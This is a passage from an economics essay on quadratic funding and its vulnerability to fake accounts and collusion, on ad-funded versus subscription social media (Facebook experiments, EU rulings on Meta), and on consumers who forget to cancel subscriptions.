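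her gain from each extra dollar of funding × *S*/√*c* = 1

Her gain from an extra dollar of funding must then equal √*c*/*S*. Adding this up over all the donors gives *S*/*S*, or 1, so the last dollar of funding is worth a dollar to the donors as a group. This level is efficient because either more or less funding would reduce the project's total benefit minus its cost. The donors reach it while each considers only her own interest, and the sponsor doesn't need to know what the project is worth to anyone.

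The proof assumes that the sponsor can pay whatever amount the formula produces. It also assumes that each donor is one real person acting independently in her own interest, and that she knows what the project is worth to her.

### A limited pool, false names and friends

Because no sponsor has unlimited money, Buterin and colleagues suggest paying only a fraction of the full match. If the sponsor paid a tenth, the 100 people who gave $1 would bring their project $1,090 instead of $10,000. Donors would then stop giving when another dollar of funding was still worth about $10 to them collectively, which is far too early but still better than donations alone for a project with many more than ten supporters. All widely supported projects would fall short by the same proportion, so the money would still be divided sensibly among them.

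Gitcoin, the grants platform that has used quadratic funding most, starts with a fixed matching pool and scales every project's match to fit it. A larger match for one project therefore leaves less for the others, which makes cheating and favouritism more damaging.

The easiest way to cheat is to donate under several names. Someone who splits $100 between 100 accounts receives $10,000 for a project that may just be her own bank account. Buterin and colleagues calculate that if the sponsor pays a tenth of the match, a fraudster needs more than ten identities to make a profit. But they leave out the unmatched part of the donations, which their formula also pays to the project. With that part included, two identities are enough to make a profit.

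Square-root voting has the same weakness. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) examines Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange whose token holders vote on its rules. If each account's voting power were the square root of its holdings, an attacker could match the power of all the honest voters by spreading $74,900 over many accounts. The same sum in one account would give the attacker 0.38 per cent of that power.

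Real people can also collude. Buterin and colleagues imagine 100 people who each put $1,000 into a sham project, collect matching funds and split the proceeds, for a profit of $9,000 each. They note that any member who secretly kept her $1,000 would lose only $199 of her payout, so the group would probably stop cooperating unless its members could watch one another.

That argument doesn't apply to friends, who may give for each other's sake without any agreement. In *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove that if even one donor cares about another's benefit, the rule gives a project too much, because it counts the same benefit twice. Suppose two people want one project and only one person wants another, but 100 of his friends donate on his behalf. If everyone gives $1, the second project gets more than 99.9 per cent of the match. Buterin and colleagues had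 already noticed the paradox that a rule meant to help communities fund what they share relies on their members having no strong ties outside it.

### Counting groups instead of people

The repairs start from the fact that the match is a sum over pairs of donors. Two people who give *a* and *b* to the same project add 2√(*ab*) to its match. One hundred people who give $1 each make 4,950 pairs, and at $2 a pair the match is the $9,900 in the table.

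A pairwise limit reduces what any two people can add to the match by repeatedly supporting the same projects. In one version, a pair whose donations would normally attract a total match of *T* attracts *T* × *M*/(*M* + *T*) instead, which is always less than the chosen limit *M*. With a limit of $10, two friends who would have attracted $90 attract only $9. The limit does little to stop someone with 100 accounts, because the accounts form 4,950 pairs and she can keep the match for each pair well below the limit.

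Miller and colleagues designed a stronger repair for Gitcoin, usually called cluster matching, which counts pairs of groups instead of pairs of people. Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it used their other donations to sort them. Everyone who gives to a project joins that project's group, and someone who divides her money equally between two projects belongs half to each. For every pair of groups, the program does the following:

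1. It ignores anyone who belongs to both groups.
2. It adds up what the remaining members of each group gave to the project, counting each donation according to how far the donor belongs to the group.
3. It multiplies the two totals, takes the square root and adds the result to the project's match.

Suppose two projects, A and B, each receive $1 from 100 people. A's donors give to nothing else. Half of B's donors also give $1 to a digital wallet, and the other half give $1 to a translation tool. For project B, the wallet group contributes 50 × $1 × ½, or $25, and so does the translation group. The square root of 25 × 25 is 25, and the program counts each pair in both directions, which makes 50. Project A gets zero because all its donors belong to one group, with no second group to pair them with. The ordinary rule would have treated A and B alike, but cluster matching gives B everything the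 two would have shared.

Something similar happened to a project called Recon in Gitcoin's October 2025 round. One of its founders complained that it ranked fifth for donations and thirteenth for number of donors, but only 28th for matching money. The organisers replied that only nine of Recon's donations, worth about $150, had qualified for a match, and that four of those came from people who had given to no other project (Giveth, *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results*, 2025).

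This penalty affects fake accounts and loyal friends, but also newcomers a project brings in from outside. A fundraiser for a rival network recalled that the matching algorithms had not recognised his donors because few of them were regular Ethereum users. He felt that Gitcoin was penalising him for trying to connect the two communities. Community Notes can infer a rater's viewpoint from a long history of ratings, but Gitcoin has only a few donations to use. It may mistake people who independently reach the same conclusion for a clique, as one organiser complained to Miller and colleagues.

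A patient fraudster could also imitate project B. With 100 accounts, she could have half give $1 to the wallet and the other half give $1 to the translation tool, which would cost her another $100. The formula would then treat her accounts like B's real supporters, so Gitcoin still has to check identities. In October 2025, donors had to qualify through Passport, a tool that scores the evidence that an account belongs to a unique person. Giveth then looked for fake donors who had passed and found that excluding them made no practical difference after cluster matching. That is reassuring, but only about the fake donors Giveth could detect.

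### What Gitcoin has funded

Gitcoin ran its first quadratic round in February 2019, with $25,000 in matching money for 25 Ethereum infrastructure projects. About 200 donors added $13,000. The Ethereum Foundation paid for most of the early matching, and cryptocurrency companies and wealthy individuals later contributed too. Gitcoin's founder, Owocki (2026), reports in *gtc retrospective* that it had channelled $72 million to open-source software and other public goods by its fifteenth round, in 2022.

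Popular projects took a large share of the funding. In the twelfth round, Gitcoin capped each project at 2.5 per cent of a $1 million pool, and only ten of 758 projects reached the cap. *Social contract of the gitcoin public goods treasury* (2026) roughly estimates that the formula would otherwise have given those ten another $414,000, which went to the other projects instead.

By October 2025, the quadratic part of the programme was much smaller. Gitcoin reports that about 1,286 people gave $36,657 to 78 projects, which shared $300,000 in matching money. Donors gave 12 cents for every dollar of matching, down from 52 cents in the first round. The average donation was $12 and directed about $99 of the sponsors' money, so it worked more like a vote than a gift. Buterin and colleagues expected this for widely supported projects, where donations would mainly show the sponsor what people valued.

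The money went to projects such as Blockscout, which lets people look up Ethereum transactions, and to tools for measuring activity across networks. Gitcoin concluded in its reviews that quadratic funding did poorly at funding the less visible underlying software.

Six of the eight volunteer organisers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed complained more broadly that the original rule rewarded popularity. All eight thought cluster matching divided the money better, and organisers used it, alone or blended with the old rule, in 32 of the 38 rounds after its introduction. The interviewers had designed cluster matching themselves, so the adoption figure is probably better evidence than the interviews. But four of the eight also worried that it gave people less reason to take part. The old rule had excited donors because "a dollar to a project" might bring in $100, and it had given projects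 a reason to advertise. Even a charitable platform can therefore face a choice between encouraging participation and dividing the money better, and Gitcoin left that choice to organisers by letting them keep using the old rule.

### Leaving cryptocurrency

Gitcoin shut down Grants Lab, its main business unit, in 2025 (Gitcoin, 2025). Owocki writes that demand for this kind of funding "completely evaporated" as investors moved their money to AI, and that Gitcoin had lost its lead in a market it created. Other platforms, including Giveth, Octant and Artizen, still use quadratic funding or something close to it.

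Gitcoin (2026) reports that on 23 July 2026 its matching pool held $10.2 million and a separate treasury for running costs held $6.9 million. It is building an app, called Techne, to help people spend more time and money in their own towns. When someone opens Amazon, the app could suggest a local shop that stocks what they need. Gitcoin says people consistently want to support local businesses and spend less time online, and it plans to judge the app by what users verifiably do in person. It also wants to use quadratic funding outside cryptocurrency, and planned a first local round for October 2026.

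Gitcoin made an earlier attempt at this with FundOSS, which it ran with Sustain, a group that supports open-source software maintainers. Sustain's *Introducing FundOSS.org* prompted a question about the Ford Foundation, which appeared among the contributors because it supports Sustain's work. So money from a conventional charity can reach such a round. But the recipients were still software projects, and their donors were probably as well connected as Gitcoin's.

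Matching funds in local politics are a simpler precedent. When Buterin and colleagues wrote, New York City was matching small donations to political candidates at six to one, up to $175. That match doesn't grow with the number of other donors, so a cheat gains no more from the hundredth fake donor than from the first. But the city has to choose the ratio and the limit more or less arbitrarily, whereas under the quadratic rule each donor's match follows from the theory.

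### Whether a donation shows endorsement

Quadratic funding makes strong support expensive. One donor has to give $100 to count as much as ten people giving $1 each. Exaggerating support therefore costs more than it would by tapping "like", and a rich donor can't outweigh a crowd just by giving as much as all of them combined. The rule measures how many people support something, and roughly how strongly, better than most rules do.

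Quadratic funding is a weaker measure of considered preference. If a dollar brings in another $100 of funding, a donor should give it whenever each dollar of funding is worth at least a cent to her. For the formula to work, she has to distinguish a project whose funding is worth one cent per dollar to her from one whose funding is worth half a cent. Few people could do that even after careful thought. Donors also face dozens of projects, and one organiser said that the result depends on how many people can "recall your project's name".

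In the October 2025 software tools round, 604 of the 1,028 donors gave to Human Passport, the identity checker they had to use to qualify for matching. They may well have found it useful, but they had also all just seen it. Projects can also promote themselves, which may take less effort than improving their work. Recon's founder, for example, had spent a lot of time advertising the fundraiser.

Donors also give before they know what their money will achieve. The October round was open for two weeks, and a donor who later felt misled could only refuse to give next time. An organiser told Miller and colleagues that he had seen loud projects lose support after a round or two when they failed to deliver, but refusing to give again is little help with a project that needs money only once.

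Quadratic funding also gives people no way to oppose a project. Buterin and colleagues considered letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. If 100 people gave $1 in favour and 50 gave $1 against, the project would receive (100 − 50)², or $2,500, instead of $10,000. This would take account of people the project harms and let ordinary donors act against suspected fraud. But they are cautious about the idea because it would also let a hostile group defund speech it disliked.

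### Asking judges, and asking later

Gitcoin has responded to these problems by letting people who examine projects more closely help decide where part of the money goes. In October 2025, it put $350,000 into *Deep Funding*, more than it allotted to either quadratic round. The method funds software that other software depends on, which ordinary donors seldom notice. A small jury judges how much some of the projects have contributed. Other people, often with the help of AI models, estimate the value of every project and earn rewards when their estimates agree with the jury's. In Gitcoin's version, they made their estimates by trading in a prediction market. Fifty evaluators made about 500 judgments of 98 software projects.

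YouTube extends a few survey answers to every video in much the same way. The jurors have more time and knowledge than a viewer answering a survey, but there are only 50 of them, and in a small field they may know the people they are judging. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* treats preventing bias in evaluators with a stake in the outcome as an unsolved problem.

Funders outside cryptocurrency are also turning to experts. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes a philanthropy platform where donors can defer to evaluators with good track records and split the cost of a project with others who want it. This addresses the public goods problem among large donors, but a project's ordinary users have no say.

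Giveth has gone further by letting software make some funding decisions. In a round with a $40,000 matching pool, people donated to bundles of 5 to 50 projects, and an AI agent divided the money among those it found most active and effective, according to Giveth's *Causes QF Round Results & Wrap‑up* (2025). This spares donors from reading as many as 50 descriptions, but their donations show only that they care about the general cause, and projects have to meet the agent's criteria instead of persuading donors.

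Quadratic funding could also pay for AI tools and datasets that anyone may use, since these are public goods, like open-source software. It would work best for those with many small users. If the main beneficiaries of a dataset were ten AI companies and each gave $10,000, the sponsor would have to add $900,000 under the formula, subsidising companies that could easily have paid for the dataset themselves.

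*Retroactive funding* pays for work after it is finished, so voters can judge what a project achieved instead of what its makers promised. Filecoin, a data-storage network, has given out more than 580,000 units of its currency this way, according to Gitcoin's *case studies*. In September 2026, holders of the cryptocurrency Zcash were voting on 37 proposals for retroactive grants.

Voters can still collude. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) studies the programme run by Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, and shows how two people with different favourites could both gain from a deal under quadratic voting. Suppose each has 100 points and a project's score is the sum of the square roots of the points it receives. If they vote separately, each gives their favourite a score of 10. If they both split their points equally between the two projects, each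 project scores √50 + √50, or about 14. The deal gives both voters 41 per cent more influence without requiring false identities.

Retroactive funding can also reward success without penalising harm, since a project that did damage gets nothing, the same as one that had no effect. Another problem is that a project's makers have to pay their bills before the vote. To help with these early costs, Gitcoin's round for tools that help communities fund public goods gave 12 projects $81,800 to start work and set aside another $60,000 for a nine-member council to award after seeing the results.

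## Facebook with and without advertising

Donors and sponsors pay for only a small part of what people use online. Advertisers pay for far more, and they still provide over 97 per cent of the revenue of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) sets out critics' argument that relying on advertising makes platforms chase attention, even with unpleasant posts. The usual proposal is a subscription, because a company paid a fixed monthly fee earns nothing extra when users scroll for another hour.

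Advertising could harm users through the ads themselves, or by changing which posts a platform promotes. Critics mostly complain about the effect on posts, but the largest experiments have tested only the ads.

### How misleading ads could hurt everyone

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that mixes entertainment with ads for a product that suits some people and not others. Ads help users judge whether the product suits them, but companies tailor and target those ads, so the product can look suitable to a user when it isn't. Sophisticated users allow for this, while naive users don't allow for it enough, which is a weakness of judgment rather than self-control.

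Suppose the product is worth $100 to people it suits and nothing to anyone else. Each user starts with an even chance of being suited, so she values it at $50. The ad appeals to 70 per cent of the people the product suits and 30 per cent of those it doesn't, but naive users think it never appeals to the wrong people. After seeing the ad, users value the product like this:

| | Sophisticated user | Naive user |
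|---|---|---|
| The ad appeals to her | $70 | $100 |
| The ad doesn't appeal to her | $30 | $23 |
| Average | $50 | $62 |

The ad helps sophisticated users choose, but it doesn't make them want the product more on average, so the seller gains nothing by reaching them. Naive users do want the product more after seeing the ad, so the seller pays the platform to reach them and raises its price. Naive users then buy things that don't suit them, and sophisticated users pay the higher price even if they have left the platform.

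Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform chooses advertising over subscriptions when ads mislead naive users enough. All users, naive or not, are then worse off than if the platform didn't exist. With subscriptions, they are exactly as well off as they would be without the platform, because a monopoly platform charges them everything its entertainment is worth to them.

Adding a paid, ad-free plan can make things worse. A platform with only a free plan loses its sophisticated users if it fills its feed with ads, which may deter it from doing so. Adding a paid plan lets it charge those users a fee and show the others as many ads as they will tolerate.

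Competition doesn't solve the problem either. Two companies selling identical products would normally undercut each other until neither made a profit. Advertising convinces some people that one product suits them better and others that its rival does, so both companies can charge more. Rival platforms would likewise cut their subscription fees to zero. But a platform gains little by cutting its *ad load*, the share of what a user sees that is advertising, because naive users overestimate how much the ads help them. Competition still reduces the ad load somewhat.

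### Taxing the ads

A tax on advertising revenue would help in this model if it were high enough to make subscriptions more profitable. Suppose a platform could earn $10 per user from ads or $7 from subscriptions. In the simplest version of the model, a 20 per cent tax would leave it with $8 from ads, so it would keep showing them. It would switch to subscriptions only if the tax exceeded 30 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate what rate a real government would need.

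Banning ads would go too far, since sophisticated users learn something from them. Nor can the government simply offer naive users a plan with fewer ads, because they would choose the one with more. The best feasible policy in the model taxes only ad loads above a set level, and adds subsidies that lower the product's price and keep the platform free. This policy would be much harder to run than a flat tax.

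The model's results depend on users staying naive. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if people become sophisticated after a disappointing purchase, heavy advertising becomes less profitable. The model also holds fixed the time people spend on the platform and the quality of its content, so its reason for preferring subscriptions differs from the critics' reason.

### Nine years without ads

Since 2013, Facebook has kept a holdout group of users who see almost no ads. It assigns people to the group at random when they open an account, and by 2022 the group had about 14.5 million users. Meta keeps the group to learn whether heavy advertising starts to damage the service, according to Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?* (2026). *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared 53,083 users with and without ads and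 found no significant difference in how much they valued Facebook.

The working-paper version, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024), describes a 2022 survey in which people in 13 countries said whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for a random sum, from $5 to $100 in the United States. Participants knew that the researchers might hold them to their answer and pay them. The median sum users would accept was $31.04 for those with ads and $31.95 for those without. Allowing for sampling error, ads might lower the median by as much as $3.06 a month or raise it by as much as $1.25.

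The typical user therefore doesn't seem to mind the ads much, although a loss of $3.06 a month would add up to about $37 a year. Users with ads spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook, so the ads reduce the attention the company gets.

Four of the study's seven authors worked at Meta and had a financial interest in the company, and a fifth worked there during the research. The other two had received unrestricted gifts from Meta. Only Meta could have supplied a nine-year comparison, but that also makes the comparison hard for outsiders to check.

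The survey reached only people who had used Facebook in the past month, so it missed anyone who had already left because of the ads. It also couldn't detect the main harm in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, because people with and without ads pay the same prices for products. And a naive user wouldn't deduct her bad purchases from what Facebook is worth to her unless she blamed Facebook for them.

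Some of the ads are misleading. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that people in the European Union saw millions of scam ads billions of times on Facebook and Instagram. Some used AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures who had supposedly profited from an investment. The finding is preliminary, and Meta can still contest it.

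### Hiding ads and swapping them

An experiment that didn't need Meta's help reached a similar result. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 American Facebook users, who installed a browser extension. After six weeks of observation, the extension hid most ads from some users and, for others, replaced each ad with one Facebook had chosen for somebody else. Each of these two groups had its own control group.

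Before the experiment, about one in eight items in participants' feeds was an ad. Hiding ads cut the ad load by 82 per cent, but people spent only 6 per cent more time on Facebook over the next six weeks. The increase wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis, though it was larger and significant when the economists reduced the influence of extremely heavy users. The main estimate implies that a 10 per cent cut in ads would raise time on Facebook by less than 1 per cent, and the estimate from Meta's holdout group is about the same.

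Swapping the ads had a larger effect, but it took longer to appear. After 19 weeks, people who saw ads meant for others were spending 13 per cent less time on Facebook than their control group. This suggests they found well-targeted ads useful, or at least less tiresome. Neither change affected how much money people wanted in return for giving up Facebook for four weeks, although that estimate was imprecise.

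The economists regard viewing ads as giving attention in exchange for using Facebook, and Facebook seems to require more attention from some people than from others. Ad load was nearly 2 percentage points lower for users whom the economists predicted would react most to ads. Age predicted a person's ad load better than anything else they measured. Someone who puts up with many ads may not mind them, but in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, naive users also accept more ads because they trust them too much. Researchers can't tell these two kinds of users apart by their time on the site.

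The participants may also have been unusually tolerant of ads, since they all joined the study by responding to one on Facebook. The extension worked only on computers. Meta's holdout group covers phones as well and wasn't recruited through ads, so the agreement between the two experiments is reassuring.

### Whether a subscription would do better

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used their results to simulate a Facebook that charged everyone a subscription and showed no ads. Its profits would be about the same as now, but consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay, would be lower because many would leave instead of paying. If people could choose between ads and a paid version, about 17 per cent would pay, but total profits, time spent and consumer surplus would barely change.

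These figures depend heavily on an assumption about what people would pay. The experiment measured how much money people wanted in exchange for giving up Facebook, which is usually far more than they would pay to keep it. The economists therefore multiplied each person's answer by 0.05, based on a gap that Sunstein reported in 2020. Someone who wanted $30 to quit is assumed to pay only $1.50 to stay. If the right multiplier were 0.10, everyone would pay twice as much, so a subscription could bring in roughly twice the revenue, while advertising would earn the same. Subscriptions could then be more profitable than advertising.

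The result for consumer surplus is also uncertain. The simulation uses Bursztyn and colleagues' finding that students wanted more money to quit Instagram if others stayed. It treats the difference as a benefit of having more people on the platform, but some of it may be fear of missing out, since those students would on average have paid for everyone to quit together. If Facebook users feel the same way, the simulation overstates how much they would lose from a subscription that drove many of them away.

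### What the ad experiments hold fixed

Both experiments changed the ads and left the rest of the feed alone. People in Meta's holdout group still use a feed run by a company that earns nearly all its money from advertising, and they still see posts from creators who compete for attention there. The experiments show how much people mind ads, but not whether advertising revenue changes what Facebook promotes. Researchers would have to compare whole platforms with different sources of income, or study one that had switched, to test that directly.

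*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2025) models how advertising might distort recommendations. In the model, a platform sells viewers' attention to advertisers and also uses it to reward creators. To encourage a talented creator to make better videos, the platform shows that creator's videos to everyone, including people who aren't interested in the subject. The better videos keep interested viewers watching, so the platform can show them more ads. Viewers spend too much time on the platform, some of it on videos they don't care about. If ads are lucrative enough, the platform can reward creators with money instead and stop showing viewers those irrelevant videos. The distortion in this model therefore comes from both how the platform rewards its creators and how it earns its income.

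### Hiding toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed the posts instead of the ads. The researchers recruited 742 people and used a browser extension to record what they did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension also hid toxic posts and comments from a random group of them. A post or comment counted as toxic if a model predicted that at least three in ten people would call it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion.

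The extension hid about 7 per cent of what these people would have seen. They spent 9 per cent less time on Facebook, and they saw 27 per cent fewer ads there and 6 per cent fewer on Twitter. They also spent 22 per cent more time on other sites, mainly other social media, so a company that cleaned up its feed alone could lose business to competitors. Their own posts and comments became 30 per cent less toxic on Facebook and 25 per cent less toxic on Twitter. Other users would benefit, but the platform wouldn't necessarily earn anything from it.

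An advertising-funded company therefore has a financial reason to leave toxic posts up. Advertisers could refuse to appear beside them, but the researchers who ran the experiment doubt that a boycott would last. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many advertisers expressed concern about the content there. The price of showing an ad a thousand times fell from about $1.75 to $0.68 the next year, but rose to $2.23 in 2024.

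This doesn't mean that users want the toxic posts. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to open the comments, apparently out of curiosity. They also seemed to want more money to read posts similar to a hateful one than to read neutral posts, though the evidence was weak. Profanity made no such difference, and people found a profane post more entertaining than a milder version. Hateful posts may attract clicks that people wouldn't endorse, while people may simply enjoy some swearing. In the Bluesky experiment that Northwestern University reported, a redesigned feed showed people less toxic content without spoiling their enjoyment.

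A subscription company would lose money from removing toxic posts only if that made subscribers cancel. The experiment measured how long people stayed, not whether they would have renewed a subscription. If people dislike hateful posts as much as they seemed to in the survey, removing them could even help a subscription business. But such a company might still try to capture people's attention if its heaviest users were the most likely to renew, and it could also earn money from people who had forgotten to cancel.

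Removing personalised ranking altogether also reduces toxicity, but with a larger drop in use. Kalra (2025) reports an experiment on a TikTok-like platform in India, with 8 million users, some of whom received random posts instead of recommendations. These users saw 27 per cent less toxic content aimed at minorities, but used the platform 35 per cent less. They also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw, so the algorithm was not the only reason such posts spread.

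### Meta's paid option in Europe

Meta began offering European users a version of Facebook and Instagram without ads in November 2023. It charged €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on phones, then cut these prices to €5.99 and €7.99 a year later. If avoiding ads is worth at most about $3 a month to the typical user, few people would subscribe for that reason alone, though some might pay for privacy.

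People who didn't pay had to let Meta use their personal data for advertising. The Digital Markets Act, a European Union law covering the largest technology companies, requires Meta to get valid consent before using data from other sources for advertising, and to offer an equivalent service to people who refuse. In July 2024, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta's offer broke this law. Meta replied that its subscription followed the direction of Europe's highest court, as Fortune (2024) reported.

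In November 2024, Meta added a third option, which was free and had less personalised ads. In April 2025, the Commission confirmed that the original offer had broken the law and fined Meta €200 million, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Meta's commitments to give EU users a choice*. The decision covers only March to November 2024, before the third option existed (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025). But Barczentewicz points out in *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?* that the Commission also wrote that Meta might still be breaking the law. In December 2025, the Commission announced that Meta would change how it presents the choices from January 2026 (European Commission, 2025).

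The new design hasn't satisfied Europe's main consumer organisation. BEUC's *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026) explains that users first choose between paying and seeing ads, and only those who choose ads can decide how much data Meta may use for them. In the previous version, a message told people they were "all set" after the first choice, so BEUC thinks most of them never reached the second. It also thinks Meta has probably kept them on personalised ads by default. Meta can count these people as having consented, but many may never have considered letting it use less of their data.

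BEUC's account doesn't give the number of people who have paid, so it can't confirm the simulation's estimate of 17 per cent. Even an accurate count would show only how many people dislike ads or tracking enough to pay Meta's price. As BEUC describes it, the paid option removes the ads and stops Meta using people's information for them, but doesn't change how Meta ranks the posts they see. As long as most users see ads, Meta has little reason to build a different feed for those who don't.

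BEUC also objects to the "ad breaks" with which Meta interrupts people who choose less personalised ads. Using less data doesn't require interruptions, and people may mind them more than ads they can scroll past. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) reports an experiment on Pandora, an internet radio service whose ads interrupt the music. Listeners who heard more ads listened less, and more of them bought the ad-free version. Meta could similarly benefit if ad breaks led people to pay or accept personalised ads.

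## Subscriptions that people forget to cancel

Someone who pays Meta to remove the ads from Facebook has thought about the purchase at least once, but she only has to do so when she signs up. The company charges her card every month until she cancels, so her tenth payment may mean that she still wants the service, or only that she hasn't got round to cancelling it.

### Paying not to exercise

Gyms are a good place to tell the two apart because they record visits and often sell single visits. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, people could choose a monthly membership for up to $85 that renewed automatically, a yearly membership for the price of ten months that did not renew automatically, or a ten-visit pass for $100.

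The economists focused on 866 monthly members who paid at least $70 a month themselves. In their first six months, these members on average paid $75 and went 4.4 times a month, or $17.27 a visit. The pass would have cost them $10 a visit, and four in five would have saved money with it.

People expect to go to the gym much more often than they do. When the economists asked 48 gym users in a Californian shopping mall how often they would go the next month, the average answer was 9.5 times, while members of the New England clubs averaged 4.2. The comparison is only suggestive, because these were different people. Monthly members also let an average of 2.3 full months pass between their last visit and the end of their membership, and paid $187 for those months, although they could have cancelled by letter. Some people may deliberately choose a flat fee because they know they will go more often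 if each visit is free, but that wouldn't explain the overestimates or the late cancellations.

Annual members had to sign up again when their year ended, and on average they paid no more than they would have for passes. Those who renewed went 6 times a month in their second year, compared with 4.4 for the whole group in its first. Among monthly members, attendance fell after the first six months, even though some of the least keen had already left. Monthly members were also 17 per cent more likely than annual members to be enrolled after 14 months, despite having paid extra to be able to leave at any time. Actively renewing is therefore much better evidence that people want a service than being renewed automatically.

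### Pricing for people who misjudge themselves

The same two economists had worked out in 2004 how companies should price a service when customers misjudge how much they will use it. Suppose a gym makes each visit $1 cheaper. A naive member who expects to go ten times will accept a monthly fee $10 higher. If she actually goes four times, the gym gives up only $4. In general, if the price doesn't affect how often she goes:

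gain from cutting the price of each use = size of the cut × (expected uses − actual uses)

Suppose a gym member expects to make ten visits a month when she joins but makes only four. She values each visit at $12, and each costs the gym $4 to provide. If the gym charged $4 a visit, she would expect to come out $80 ahead and would pay up to $80 a month to join. That fee would all be profit, since the visit charges would just cover the gym's costs. If visits were free, she would pay up to $120 a month, her four visits would cost the gym $16, and its profit would be $104. The gym therefore does best with a high monthly fee and free visits.

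The pricing reverses for tempting things that people use more than they expect. A company can then earn more by charging less to join and more per use. Suppose a customer of a film-rental service expects to rent four films a month but rents ten. In advance, she values each film at $5, and each costs the company $1 to supply. If the company charged $1 a film, she would pay up to $16 a month to join, and its profit would come only from that fee. If it dropped the monthly fee and charged $5 a film, it would make $4 on each of the ten, or $40. She would spend $50 after expecting to spend $20. The theory fits the low entry prices and high later charges of credit cards and gambling.

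Sophisticated customers can benefit from the same prices, because free visits help them exercise and expensive films help them watch less. In the theory, self-control problems leave customers worse off only if they are naive.

Naive customers also underestimate how long they will stay subscribed, which gives companies a reason to start with a low price, raise it later and make cancelling difficult. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) models a subtler method, in which a company chooses the length of a free trial to influence how closely customers watch for its end.

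### What happens when a card expires

A subscriber whose payment card expires or gets lost usually has to enter new details to keep her subscription. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used card replacements to study what people do when they have to decide whether to keep a subscription. They used a card network's records from 2017 to 2021 for ten large American services, including entertainment, newspapers and home security. The services lost an average of 8 per cent of their original subscribers in each of the two months around a card replacement, compared with 2 per cent in other months.

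The economists then assumed that all subscribers reconsider when their card is replaced, and estimated how often they reconsider in other months. They simulated ten years of payments and compared the revenue with what each service would earn if its subscribers reconsidered every month. The last column is calculated from the one before it.

| Service | Chance of reconsidering in a given month | Extra revenue from inattention | Share of revenue that depends on inattention |
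|---|---|---|---|
| B | 18% | 230% | 70% |
| J | 29% | 125% | 56% |
| I | 5% | 116% | 54% |
| A | 11% | 110% | 52% |
| F | 9% | 87% | 47% |
| D | 9% | 59% | 37% |
| C | 27% | 51% | 34% |
| H | 10% | 41% | 29% |
| E | 13% | 40% | 29% |
| G | 50% | 14% | 12% |
| Average | 18% | 87% | 42% |

Sellers earn the most from inattention when subscribers soon stop wanting the service. Service B's subscribers are no less attentive than average, but they value the service at barely more than its price when they join, so most of them soon have a reason to leave. Service H's subscribers reconsider about half as often, but they value the service far more when they join.

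The records can't show whether people forgot to cancel or found it too much trouble. If trouble were the whole explanation, it would raise revenue by an average of 120 per cent instead of 87. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the larger cause. Some people who let a subscription lapse may have wanted to keep it, since about a fifth of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more eventually came back. In *Discussion*, a set of comments on the paper, Strulov-Shlain concludes that much of the revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers, but that we can't tell how bad this is without knowing why they stay.

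The data end before ChatGPT was released, so they don't show how many people pay for AI assistants they have stopped using.

### Readers who expected to forget

These estimates cover only people who signed up, so they leave out anyone who stayed away because they expected to forget to cancel. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, looked for those people in an experiment with 1.39 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper in 2018. The newspaper offered each reader a trial of two or four weeks, either free or for €0.99. Some trials, chosen at random, became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, and the others ended automatically. The full price eventually rose to €34.99 a month, and readers had to phone, write or use a contact page to cancel.

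Automatic renewal reduced the number of people who subscribed during the trial period by 35 per cent. Over the whole study, which continued for about 20 months after the trials, it reduced the number who ever subscribed by 23 per cent. The people it kept as paying customers hardly read the newspaper.

Miller and colleagues estimate that between 45 and 65 per cent of readers are prone to inertia. In any month when such a reader wants to cancel, she has about an 85 per cent chance of failing to do so. If she first wants to cancel during the trial, she will pay for nearly six unwanted months on average (0.85/(1 − 0.85)). Kleinberg and colleagues' formula for the unwanted part of a scrolling session has the same form, with videos in place of months. But most readers prone to inertia seem to know that they are. Miller and colleagues' model classes 83 to 92 per cent of them as sophisticated, and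 these readers avoid trials that aren't worth the risk.

Naive readers were up to five times as common among those who accepted automatic renewal as among readers in general, because the sophisticated ones had turned it down. This helps to reconcile the experiment with the card data, since a study of existing subscribers will find many people who renewed without meaning to, even if most of the public has not. The exact share of naive readers depends on the model used to separate readers who feared forgetting to cancel from those who simply disliked the offer. The estimate also comes from one newspaper, whose readers could see the terms before they signed up. A company that hid its terms would probably get more unintended renewals.

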